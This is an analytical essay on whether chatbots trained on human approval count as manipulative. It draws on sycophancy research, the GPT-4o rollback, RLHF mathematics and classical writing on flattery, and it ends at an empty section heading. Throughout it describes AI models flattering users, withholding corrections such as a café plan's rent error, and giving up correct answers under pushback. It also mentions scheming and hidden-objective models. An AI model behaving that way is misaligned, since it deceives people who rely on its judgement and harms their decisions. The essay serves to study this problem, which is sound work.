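# Would an AI Trained to Please People Count as Manipulative by Human Moral Standards?

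## The question and the concepts it needs

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are computer programs that answer people in ordinary language. Companies build them in two broad stages, first training them on an enormous amount of human writing and then adjusting them towards the kinds of answers that people rate highly. The second stage makes chatbots more useful, but it has a known side effect that researchers call sycophancy, in which chatbots agree with users or praise them more than is warranted.

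Many people would consider a sycophantic colleague manipulative if he chose every remark to win approval, even if each remark were pleasant on its own. Does the same judgement apply to a chatbot whose training rewarded it for winning approval?

Users and state officials already link AI sycophancy to manipulation. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined discussions among ChatGPT users. One user warns of "sycophantic manipulation", and some stop conversing with the chatbot and use it only for practical tasks. In October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the complaints cite the sycophancy of some of its models as evidence that the company was working to manipulate users.

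This charge is different from the claim that people use AI to manipulate one another, which certainly happens. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) recounts an experiment in which an AI given hidden manipulative objectives shifted participants towards harmful options in financial and emotional decisions. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, set such cases aside and ask whether a system can manipulate people when its designers never meant it to. Training on approval raises this question because a company can get flattery when it asked only for answers people like.

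Whether AI is dangerous is a separate question. Most of what the eight states allege concerns danger, including encouragement of violence and suicide, bad medical advice, and software agents that commit computer crimes. A chatbot that gave lethal medical advice with complete candour would not be manipulating anyone, and one that flattered people could still leave them better off. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports something close to the second case. The ordinary model in its experiment was measurably sycophantic, but on average its advice made people more accurate on questions that had a correct answer. The result may not apply to decisions tied to a person's identity, as the researchers concede, and flattery may have misled some people despite the average gain. But it does show that a sycophantic model isn't necessarily a harmful one.

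### How a chatbot learns to please

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program first trained to predict text. The model predicts the next word in a passage, and training adjusts its internal numbers so that the right word becomes a little more likely next time. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text in the manner of the people who wrote it, including their knowledge, courtesy and flattery. Carroll and colleagues point out that human text contains manipulative behaviour, and that models trained on internet text seem to pick it up. This can happen before anyone has rated the model's answers.

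Further training turns the text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's procedure. OpenAI first trains the model on ideal answers written by humans or existing models. It then has the model respond to prompts, rates the responses, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. People cannot read every answer, so developers commonly use a reward model, a second model trained on human comparisons of answers to predict which one people would prefer. In this report, "approval training" means this whole procedure of adjusting a model towards answers that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highly.

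Approval training can make a model flatter users even if nobody asks for flattery, because it strengthens whatever earns high ratings. An answer's rating can differ from its merit, which is how accurate and useful it is for the user. Approval training improves the model when ratings follow merit, but makes it sycophantic when people rate pleasant answers above sound ones. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of optimising language models for users' well-being, describes how support for a user's feelings turns into endorsement of the user's beliefs if raters reward affirmation.

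In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, after training it with an extra reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI reported that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company withdrew the update within days. It wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", and its early assessment was that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

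Companies can train for more than approval; OpenAI, for example, also rates answers for correctness and safety. Training can also discourage sycophancy as well as encourage it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran an automatic classifier over conversations in which people had asked for personal guidance, partly to test whether Claude praised ideas in proportion to their merit. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison 2026). After Anthropic added training data on relationship guidance, the rate in that domain was half as high in Claude Opus 4.7 as in Opus 4.6. A model trained on approval therefore won't necessarily flatter people on every subject, and the charge of manipulation concerns the cases where the training for approval outweighs these other influences.

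### The café plan

Suppose a user who wants to open a café asks an assistant what it thinks of the business plan. The landlord is asking $6,000 a month, but the user has entered this as the rent for a quarter. The plan therefore shows annual rent of $24,000 instead of $72,000, and its forecast profit of $20,000 should be a loss of $28,000. The landlord's offer is in the same document, so anyone who compared the two figures would catch the mistake. The assistant replies that the concept is charming, the menu well judged and the finances carefully thought through, and the user gives the reply a thumbs-up.

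Suppose also that during training, honest criticism of plans like this one earned fewer thumbs-up than praise did, and each round made praise a little more likely. By the time the model receives the café plan, it has learned to praise such plans.

A human consultant could be in the assistant's position. Her clients rate her after every session, and her pay depends on the ratings. Over the years, clients have marked her down for bad news but not for praise. She reads the same plan and gives the same reply. She has plainly failed her client, and it is natural to call her manipulative too. But we don't know whether she noticed the rent and kept quiet, or had long ago stopped looking for things that clients dislike hearing. Her conduct looks different depending on which it was, and it is not obvious what the corresponding fact about the assistant would be.

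The café example is milder than some real cases. During the GPT-4o episode, a Reddit user said they had pitched ChatGPT a joke business selling excrement on a stick. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*, ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* mentions the same pitch, along with a report that ChatGPT endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication.

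The example assumes that criticism lowers approval, and there is experimental support for this. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, two were instructed to be mildly or strongly agreeable, and the baseline had no such instruction. Two hundred people each discussed policy questions, such as the four-day working week, with one of the versions. The accuracy-first version scored 3.66 out of five for respect, against 4.47 for the strongly agreeable one, and 3.76 for satisfaction, against 4.41 for the baseline. But it was by far the most reliable in a separate test, where a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer. It finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the baseline and 8.7% for the strongly agreeable version.

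The baseline's behaviour most closely resembles the café case. Naveed and Fain had each version give feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems, with and without a remark from the user. When the user said they liked the piece, the baseline's feedback was more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons that showed a difference, and when the user said they had written it, the figure was 79.5%. Someone who shares their own café plan has usually written it and likes it.

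The experiment gives the café example only limited support. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as how much it agreed, so participants may have disliked how the accuracy-first version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. They were also answering a survey about policy discussions, which differs from clicking thumbs up or down in a conversation about a business plan. And neither sycophantic version scored significantly better than the baseline, so the experiment doesn't show that extra flattery wins approval. But the example depends only on the weaker claim that an assistant that corrects people gets less approval than one that is ordinarily agreeable.

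### What manipulation is, and when it is wrong

Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons, and coercion, which leaves a person no reasonable alternative, as a robber's threat does. The word is usually a criticism. Philosophers dispute its definition, with rival accounts based on hidden influence, trickery, pressure and the influencer's state of mind.

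Everyday examples are clearer than the definitions. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses an imaginary pair, Irving and Tonya. Irving wants Tonya to do one thing, she plans to do another, and he has failed to persuade her with reasons. He might make her feel guilty about her preference (a guilt trip), nag her until she gives in, make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his (gaslighting), or charm her into wanting to please him. Flattery is an obvious way to charm her.

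The assistant in the café case also flatters, but Irving flatters Tonya to get her to do something in particular. If the assistant's praise is aimed at anything, it is aimed at the user's good opinion and the click that records it, not at whether the café opens. The same goes for the consultant, who may not care whether her client signs the lease.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two questions about manipulation. The identification question is which forms of influence count as manipulation, and the evaluation question is when and why manipulation is wrong. An interrogator who plays on a captured terrorist's feelings to find a hidden bomb manipulates her, but few people would say that he acts wrongly on balance. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, borrow a gentler case from the philosopher Allen Wood, in which a politician silences a heckler by skilful manipulation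 instead of calling security, and the audience might well applaud. Given such cases, few philosophers hold that manipulation is always wrong. Marcia Baron defends the view that there is a presumption against it. On her view, some settings cancel the presumption altogether, as with trickery in a game. In other settings manipulation is still a wrong, but good consequences can outweigh it.

Jongepier and Klenk describe a further reason Wood gives for keeping the moral verdict out of the definition. People explain what is wrong with social media by saying that it is manipulative, and this explanation would lose much of its force if "manipulative" just meant "wrongful". The point also applies to chatbots. Calling the café assistant manipulative is informative only if one can describe how it influences the user and then say what is bad about that kind of influence.

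Whether the target is harmed does not determine whether an act is manipulative. Suppose Tonya has resolved to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping her resolution. She is better off, but he has still manipulated her, and it would plausibly have been better to find another way. Likewise, if the café owner had spotted the rent error the next morning and lost nothing, the consultant could not use that as a defence.

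### Who or what stands accused

The consultant is the only person to accuse, because she learned from the ratings, talks to the client and takes the fee. With the assistant, these roles are divided. The model produces the praise, which the training process made likely, and the company set up the training, released the model and earns the money.

Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, argue that language models are not sycophants, because a sycophant fawns to gain an advantage and models have no interests and no concept of advantage. They prefer to call models "complacent", meaning prone to let a user's claims stand because training favoured agreement. Developers and executives can be sycophants in the full sense, and may exploit a complacent model to keep customers comfortable, but well-intentioned developers can also produce one by accident. This is a fair objection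 to calling models sycophants in the ordinary human sense. It is a weaker objection to calling them manipulative, because philosophers disagree about how much of a motive a manipulator needs. Researchers also measure sycophancy only as a pattern in answers, which a model can show whether or not it has motives.

The case for blaming the training process is that the selection happens there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries many variations of a digital platform and keeps those that increase some target behaviour, such as purchases. The platform could end up with features that people would call manipulative if a person had chosen them deliberately. Approval training does something similar with replies. But a training process is not an agent in any ordinary sense, and it has no dealings with the café owner. It may make the model's praise suspect without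 being the manipulator. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* reports that some ChatGPT users blame users themselves, and users do supply many of the ratings. The café owner, however, supplied at most a tiny share of them and never asked to be misled about the rent.

The company is the only candidate that plainly consists of people with intentions. The eight states allege that OpenAI set out to manipulate users, raise engagement and build dependency. OpenAI's own account of April 2025 suggests carelessness instead. It launched the update because the users who tried it liked it, although some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off and no test in the release process tracked sycophancy. In effect, the company chose the update by whether people approved, which is also how training selects replies. OpenAI's account does not refute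 the states, since a company has an interest in describing its mistakes as innocent, but carelessness may be enough for the charge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists, as one option, calling an algorithm manipulative when its designer took too little care to prevent it from dealing with users in manipulative ways.

Deciding whether the company is manipulative would not settle whether the model is. Carroll and colleagues attribute "intent", in a technical sense, to a system that can be understood as planning how its behaviour serves an objective. In the same passage, they insist that the system's designers remain responsible for its safety.

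## The argument from the manipulative person

People who call a chatbot manipulative are usually comparing it with a person, such as the colleague who chooses every remark to win approval. Written out, the comparison is an argument with four premises:

1. What wins approval shapes the system's conduct.
2. An answer can win approval without merit.
3. A person whose conduct took shape in this way would be manipulative.
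4. The standard that applies to the person also applies to the system.

If all four are true, the system is manipulative.

Approval shapes the system's conduct only if it explains that conduct, so it isn't enough that the system happens to please people. A language model might flatter the café owner only because people in its training text flatter one another, in which case the ratings would not explain the flattery. Agreement can also be a side effect of training for helpfulness. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a paper on the limits of learning from human feedback, points out that assuming the user is right makes an assistant seem more helpful. It cites evidence that models become drastically worse at simple arithmetic when a user asserts that 1 + 1 = 956446. Approval would still help explain this agreement if people rated the answers for helpfulness. The café example simply assumes that approval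 shapes the system's conduct.

An answer can clearly win approval without merit, but the argument works only if this happened often in the ratings that trained the model. Fortune (2026) quotes research by Anthropic that found sycophancy to be common among AI assistants and "likely driven in part by human preference judgments favoring sycophantic responses". The café owner's case shows how this can happen, because a user who has missed the rent error can't mark the assistant down for missing it too.

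The premise about the person is much more doubtful. Knowing that approval shaped how someone acts doesn't settle whether they are manipulative now. Parents who praise a child for admitting she broke a window are shaping her conduct through approval, and she may grow up more honest than most people. So a person must meet some further condition to count as manipulative, and ancient writers on flattery suggested several.

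### The flatterer in ancient ethics

In Plato's *Gorgias* (translated by W.R.M. Lamb in *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 3*, 1925), Socrates compares flattery with cookery. A doctor studies the patient's body and can explain why a treatment works. A cook who serves whatever people enjoy never asks which pleasures are good for them, and doesn't know why they enjoy the food. The cook has only a knack, based on remembering what usually happens. Socrates calls it flattery to serve another's pleasure "without regard for the better and the worse". He adds that if a cook and a doctor had to compete before a jury of children over which of them understood food, the doctor would starve.

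Approval training closely resembles this, since it works without any account of why people liked a reply. Like the children, the café owner can't tell the better adviser from the more agreeable one. Socrates also gets his opponent Callicles to accept that someone can gratify a whole crowd at once without considering what is best, which fits a model trained on many people's ratings. The cook needs only the knack to do this, and doesn't have to plan or lie.

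But Plato's category of flattery is very broad. Socrates and Callicles agree that it includes flute-playing, because flute-playing aims only at pleasure, and nobody would call a flautist manipulative for that. The *Gorgias* therefore better supports the charge that chatbots flatter than the charge that they manipulate.

In Book 4 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes two sorts of people who are too pleasant. The obsequious person praises everything and opposes nothing, with no aim beyond being pleasant, while the flatterer does the same for money or what money buys. The quarrelsome person is at the opposite extreme and doesn't care whom he hurts. The admirable person in the middle has an unnamed virtue that resembles friendliness. This person prefers to give pleasure, but will cause a little pain when going along with others would bring them great harm or disgrace.

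The consultant who praises the café plan has failed by this standard, because mentioning the rent would have hurt a little and might have prevented a large loss. Her vice is flattery if she praised the plan for her fees, and obsequiousness if she did it only because she can't bear to disappoint a client.

The philosophers Cody Turner and Nir Eisikovits have applied Aristotle's distinction to chatbots. In a summary of the argument for Bentley University's *Philosophy Research Colloquium*, Turner calls AI sycophancy an Aristotelian vice that can take the form of either obsequiousness or flattery. Turner also thinks that sycophancy rules out true friendship with an AI and is unusually hard to get rid of because people are biased towards validation.

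Flattery seems to me harder to attribute to a model than obsequiousness, because Aristotle's flatterer profits from his praise, while in the café case the company profits. But obsequiousness supports the argument less. A host who agrees with every guest because he is afraid to disagree is weak, and his guests may learn to discount what he says, but few of them would call him manipulative.

Plutarch, writing about five centuries after Plato, asked how to tell a flatterer from a friend. Friends are pleasant too, so pleasantness can't be the test. Plutarch compares the flatterer to a perfume and the friend to a medicine that also smells sweet, but whose smell is incidental to its purpose. The flatterer also has no settled character and takes on the tastes of whoever he is with, like a cuttlefish changing colour. Plutarch therefore suggests testing him by praising a way of life one used to condemn,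 or proposing something absurd, to see whether he applauds.

Researchers now test chatbots in much the same way. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* describes an experiment that put each question to a model both with and without a remark such as "I think the answer is X", where X was wrong. Comparing the answers separated the errors caused by the remark from those the model made anyway. Plutarch thought a failed test exposed a false friend's motives, but the researchers were more cautious. They noted that sycophancy in people typically implies intentional flattery or insincere agreement, and defined it in models only as output that affirms a user's belief whether or not the belief is correct.

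Plutarch also warns that clever flatterers mix in a little fake frankness, as cooks add something bitter to a sweet dish. An assistant that criticised the café's logo but said nothing about the rent would be doing this, and it would look honest to anyone who only counted its critical remarks.

### From pleasing people to steering them

Marcia Baron's *Manipulativeness* (2003) begins with the fact that manipulation involves influencing people, which the ancient accounts of flattery mention only in passing. Baron examines the character trait rather than the individual act, and borrows Aristotle's model of a virtue as a mean between two extremes. On this model, manipulativeness is the vice of going too far in influencing others. Baron takes seriously the claim that one can also go too far in the opposite direction, and asks what that vice would be. An example might be a person who watches a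 friend sign a ruinous lease and says nothing because interfering would be rude.

The café assistant is hard to place on this scale. It leaves the plan alone and keeps quiet about the rent, so it looks more like the friend who won't interfere than like a manipulator. The obsequious host is also hard to place, because he lets other people steer him. If approval-seeking were only this, the premise about the person would be false, and nearly the opposite of the truth.

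A good reply is that praise can steer someone's opinion of the person giving it. A consultant who tells a client that his finances are carefully thought through, in order to get a high rating from him, is managing what he thinks of her. He has come to her for information, so this is plausibly a case of excess on Baron's scale. She may not even have to notice that she is doing it, since both Baron and the philosopher Kate Manne allow that people can manipulate without consciously meaning to. So the premise is much more plausible for someone who uses pleasant remarks to manage people than for someone who is merely too soft to give bad news.

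You can't tell from a sycophancy score which of these a model resembles. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that AI researchers use "sycophancy" for agreeing with false claims, for excessive praise and for withholding corrections. Excessive praise works on the listener's feelings, so it suits a manipulator, while withholding a correction may just be timidity. The café assistant's reply contains both excessive praise and a withheld correction.

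### Does the argument prove too much?

Approval shapes nearly everyone. Children learn manners from their parents' smiles and frowns, teachers read their student evaluations, and politicians need votes. If being shaped by approval were enough to make a person manipulative, almost everyone would be manipulative, and calling a chatbot manipulative would not be much of a criticism.

Versions of this thought appear in the debate about AI sycophancy. Simanaitis Says (2026) quotes a letter to *Science* by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, who says that humans "are also likely to behave sycophantically". A commenter in Leiter Reports' *What to do about the sycophancy of large language models* (2026) compares the models to students, employees and subordinates, who tell those in authority what they want to hear, and recommends asking all of them for criticism and praising it when they give it.

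I don't think we can answer this argument by saying that chatbots are worse than people. Even a perfect comparison would show only that models flatter more than people do, not that flattering people makes anyone manipulative. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did find that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In a letter, Meng questions this comparison because its human answers included highly rated online comments and expert responses, which may not reflect how people behave in real social life. A friend talking in person is probably gentler than a stranger online.

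A child who says thank you because adults once smiled when she did isn't manipulating anybody, but a child who cries at will because she has learned that tears at bedtime earn another story probably is. Similarly, one teacher might learn from her evaluations to explain things more clearly, while another learns that giving higher marks brings better evaluations. Approval shaped the behavior of all four, so being shaped by approval can't be what distinguishes the manipulative ones. The difference between the teachers is that the first one's students approve of her because she teaches them better, whereas the second has found a way to be liked that doesn't depend on teaching.

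Politicians divide in the same way. When Socrates asks about public speakers in the *Gorgias*, Callicles replies that some have regard for the citizens and others don't. Socrates accepts the division, and describes the better kind of speaker as one who persists in saying what is best, whether or not the audience enjoys it. (He doubts that Callicles has ever seen one.)

Winning approval without merit isn't always manipulative either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of dressing up for a date or an interview. Wearing a smart suit once is very weak evidence of what someone is like day to day, yet it would be odd to call it manipulation. One plausible reason is that interviewers expect the suit and allow for it. The café owner, by contrast, asked for an opinion of the plan and has no reason to discount the answer.

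The objection therefore defeats the premise as stated but suggests a better one. A person is plausibly manipulative if she has learned to say what pleases people, whether or not it is true or useful, and says it to people who are relying on her judgement. This excludes the polite child, the good teacher and the candidate in the suit, but still covers the consultant, at least in the version where she saw the rent and kept quiet.

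It also matters whether her conduct still depends on approval. The child whose parents praised her for honesty would have turned out differently with different parents, but as an adult she tells the truth even when a lie would please. The café assistant would also have turned out differently with different ratings, but it resembles the consultant rather than the honest adult only if it also adjusts its answers to what the current user would like to hear. The ordinary model that Naveed and Fain tested did something like this, giving warmer feedback when users said that they liked a piece of work or had written it.

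### Deserving approval and getting it

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces human motives, thinks people have an innate drive for approval, which he calls "Approval Reward" and considers the source of most prestige-seeking. In his view, this drive and a similar reward for sympathy are very weak in sociopaths, who often want dominance because of a different drive.

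If Byrnes is right, some of the most manipulative people care unusually little about approval. A sociopath who flatters you is using your good opinion to get something else. Byrnes's account of why the drive for approval evolved further distinguishes wanting approval from using it. A perfectly strategic agent could get every selfish benefit of caring about approval by acting as if it cared only when that helped it. Human beings are not that strategic, especially when young. On his account, they do better by wanting to fit in for its own sake, even though they keep wanting it when it gains them nothing.

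Byrnes's account of sociopaths is a hypothesis, and sociopaths aren't the only manipulators. People who crave approval also sulk, fish for compliments and make their friends feel guilty. So the contrast counts against treating the desire for approval itself as the fault, but it doesn't show that the desire is innocent.

The fault may lie in wanting only to get approval, rather than to deserve it. Someone who wants to deserve approval takes little pleasure in praise for work she knows is bad, while someone who only wants to get it is content with praise whether or not the work is good. Suppose the consultant finds the rent error an hour after her client has given her five stars. She'll be embarrassed and call him if she wants to deserve the rating, but she has no reason to call if she only wants to get it.

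Approval training rewards undeserved praise as much as sound advice if both get a thumbs-up, and nothing in the procedure corresponds to the consultant's embarrassment. The timing makes this worse, because the café owner clicks at the end of the conversation, before paying any rent, and the click stands even if the business fails. People who fake merit, by contrast, risk being found out by friends and colleagues over the years, which gives even a selfish person some reason to deserve approval. A company can narrow the gap between getting approval and deserving it by also rewarding correctness, as OpenAI does, but it is then training for something other than approval.

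Rewarding a model for getting approval doesn't settle what it ends up wanting, if it wants anything. Ajeya Cotra made this point in 2021 by imagining an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some candidates are "saints", who sincerely want to look after the child's long-term interests. Others are "sycophants", who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term, or "schemers", who have plans of their own. All of them can do well in the interview, so the child can't safely choose by how much it likes their answers. Developers who select models by their performance have a similar problem. "Sycophancy" has since become a label for observable behaviour, although Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) still defines it in terms of a goal, as a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly pursue[s] human approval".

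Cotra's sycophant would easily satisfy the repaired premise, because it pursues approval whether or not it deserves it. But a model could praise the café plan without pursuing anything. It may just have acquired a habit of praising business plans, especially when their owners sound hopeful. *Governing AI through character*, a study of Anthropic's public writing, notes that the company introduced its research on hidden objectives with the story of King Lear, whose two elder daughters flatter him because they understand the test he has set. A model with only the habit would be closer to Plato's cook, who remembers what people liked without knowing why. Naveed and Fain's results are consistent with either kind of model.

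This matters for the premise that the same standard applies to the person and the system. *Governing AI through character* observes that the word "sycophancy" combines a judgement about truth with a moral one. To call something sycophantic is to condemn it as insincere, and the experiments don't measure insincerity. One possible response is to look for a vice that doesn't require an agent. *Human-in-the-feedback-loop*, a talk for the Australasian Association of Philosophy, asks whether combining many people's preferences in training could produce a collective vice, a trait that damages people's knowledge without belonging to anyone in particular. This would be a real criticism of the system, but it would differ from the one we make of a manipulative person, and the argument depended on the two being the same.

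The closest human comparison is probably the consultant who stopped looking for bad news years ago. She didn't see the rent error and has no plan to deceive her client, but her praise comes from long practice at being liked, and he relies on it. Anyone who would call her manipulative, or merely obsequious or careless, has a strong reason to describe the assistant the same way.

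## How training on approval shapes what a model says

The argument from the manipulative person starts from the premise that approval shapes the system's conduct. So far, the café example has relied on this premise without support. Whether the premise is true of a real chatbot depends on how ratings change a model during training and how much the model flattered people before anyone rated its answers.

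### From comparisons to a policy

After learning to predict human text, a chatbot learns to imitate a set of example answers, a step that researchers call supervised fine-tuning. If those answers flatter people, the chatbot will learn to flatter people too.

The next step is to collect people's ratings of the model's answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which the fine-tuned model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. These comparisons are often easier to collect than ideal answers written by experts.

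A reward model then turns the comparisons into scores. It usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise contests. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores, or rewards, of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit people's choices as closely as possible. Two answers with equal rewards should each win half the time, and the gap between two rewards is the natural logarithm of the odds that one answer beats the other. The formula doesn't include the reason for a choice, so an answer that beats its rival 70% of the time because it is accurate gets the same advantage as one that does so because it is flattering.

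The last step, reinforcement learning, trains the model towards answers with high scores. It helps here to think of the model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Developers don't simply maximise the reward, because the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those that people compared, and a model that chases its scores too hard can end up repeating a few favourites. Instead they maximise the average reward minus a penalty, which is a number β (beta) multiplied by a measure of how far the policy has drifted from the starting model. A small β lets the ratings change the model a great deal. The best policy under this rule gives each answer a probability proportional to

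starting probability × exp(reward / β)

Rafailov and colleagues' own method adjusts the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but it is designed to reach the same best policy.

### The café plan in numbers

Suppose the assistant can only either praise plans like the café owner's or point out the rent error. Before reinforcement learning, it praises the plan 20% of the time. Raters comparing the two replies prefer praise 70% of the time, so the odds in favour of praise are 7 to 3 and its reward is higher by ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

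With β = 0.5, this gap multiplies the odds of praise by exp(0.85/0.5), or about 5.5. The starting odds were 1 to 4, or 0.25, so the new odds are about 1.37, a probability of about 58%. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 4,900 and the assistant praises over 99% of such plans.

The penalty explains why praise stops at 58% in the milder case. Praising every plan would raise the average reward by 0.68, but the penalty for drifting that far would be 0.80, so the net result would be worse than leaving the model unchanged.

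Neither result matches the raters' own split. Three raters in ten wanted the assistant to mention the rent, yet with β = 0.1 it almost never does. Even if only 56% of raters had preferred praise, β = 0.1 would have raised praise from 20% to 74%. Training on approval can also reduce flattery. If 70% of raters had preferred the correction, β = 0.5 would have cut praise from 20% to about 4%.

Real replies vary in quality, so praise competes with good corrections as well as bad ones. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this case in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). They prove that under mild optimisation, sycophancy grows if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Agreeing answers can win most comparisons without meeting this condition. For example, if praise beats nine corrections out of ten by 60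 to 40, but loses by 99 to 1 to the tenth, which explains the mistake unusually well, then praise wins 54% of all comparisons. The corrections still have the higher average reward, because the one large loss outweighs the nine narrow wins.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an early version of Anthropic's chatbot, on 266 misconceptions. The reward model scored a convincing sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time, but it usually scored a correction that also explained the mistake above the sycophantic answer. With the hardest misconceptions, the sycophantic answer still beat the explanation almost half the time.

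Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one, had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Ratings therefore discourage agreement with mistakes more often than they reward it, though the exceptions are common. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from three collections of comparisons between answers. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins in favour of agreement were often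 in cases where it was appropriate.

The café owner may be a worse judge than these raters, because an owner who gives a thumbs-up is rating the answer to their own question. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the same person asks the question and rates the answers, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it.

### Copying and selection

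In the worked example, the assistant already praised one plan in five before reinforcement learning, a habit it had copied from its training text. With β = 0.5, selection by ratings raised that share by 38 percentage points. Nobody could tell from a single reply whether its praise came from copying or from selection.

Early evidence suggested that models learned to agree with users mostly by copying human text. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2023) asked models questions about politics, philosophy and language-processing research, each preceded by a short biography of a user who held a particular view. On philosophy and language processing, the largest models gave the answer that matched the user's view more than 90% of the time. Models trained with 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning did this about as often as models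 trained with none. Perez and colleagues suggest that the habit comes from internet text, where people on sites such as Reddit often talk to others who share their views. However, their reward models also gave higher scores to answers that matched the user's view, so reinforcement learning did not discourage the habit.

Sharma and colleagues tested the influence of ratings more directly. They used a language model to label 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then checked which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but truthfulness also helped, and no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Some kinds of sycophancy, including repeating a user's mistakes, increased as Claude 2 went through reinforcement learning, though the model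 was already sycophantic when that training began. However, the tendency to repeat mistakes weakened when the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model.

More recent studies use small open models whose developers have published a copy from each stage of training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests of sycophancy on three such models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. After supervised fine-tuning, every model already scored at least 92% of its later score after training on preferences. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One test uses requests for advice, which makes it the closest to the café case. On that test, OLMo 3's sycophancy score was 53% after the first stage of training, 84% after fine-tuning and 88% after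 preference training.

These figures understate the influence of approval if approval also shaped the fine-tuning examples. More powerful models wrote a sizeable part of the examples, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, and those models had already been through preference training. Internet text now also contains a lot of chatbot output. A model can therefore copy a habit that ratings reinforced in an earlier model.

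Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a larger effect of preference training in OLMo 3. When the user objected to a correct answer, the model abandoned it 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time after. In Yang and colleagues' test of the same behaviour, the rate rose by only 3.3 points. Their simulated user argued harder, adding justifications and citations, and the model already abandoned correct answers about 60% of the time before preference training.

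Hardly any of the rise in Blank and colleagues' experiment came from people who liked agreement. In nearly half of the comparisons used to train OLMo 3, the developers had a large model write the preferred answer and a small model write the rejected one, expecting OLMo 3 to learn from the difference in quality. The large model happened to be 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to an objection. OLMo 3 picked up this tendency even though the comparisons contained no clear examples of it. When Blank and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers in this part of the data, the trained model gave in only 0.6% of the time. So preference training can select for sycophancy even when the cause isn't anyone's approval of it.

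*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers disagree partly because they measure two different behaviours. One is deference to a claim that comes with the question, such as "I think the answer is B". Models trained only to predict text already did this, and they deferred more to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) mentions a study of OLMo 2 in which a similar habit appeared very early in training, within the first few billion word fragments of text.

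The other behaviour is giving up an answer when the user replies "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." In Yao and colleagues' tests, models that had only learned to predict text mostly kept their answers, while every model with further training gave them up more often. This doesn't show that ratings were responsible, because Tülu 3 gave in most readily after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then made it firmer. The difference between these two training stages doesn't explain every conflicting result either, since the text predictors that Yang and colleagues tested gave in to objections more often than the finished chatbots did.

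These studies suggest that models learn much of their flattery by copying, before anyone rates their answers. Ratings then strengthen or weaken it, depending on what people preferred and how hard the developer optimised for those preferences. Training on ratings does seem to favour flattery strongly in some cases, probably including the GPT-4o update. But the fact that a chatbot went through approval training doesn't show that ratings caused its flattery.

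### What training gives a model an incentive to do

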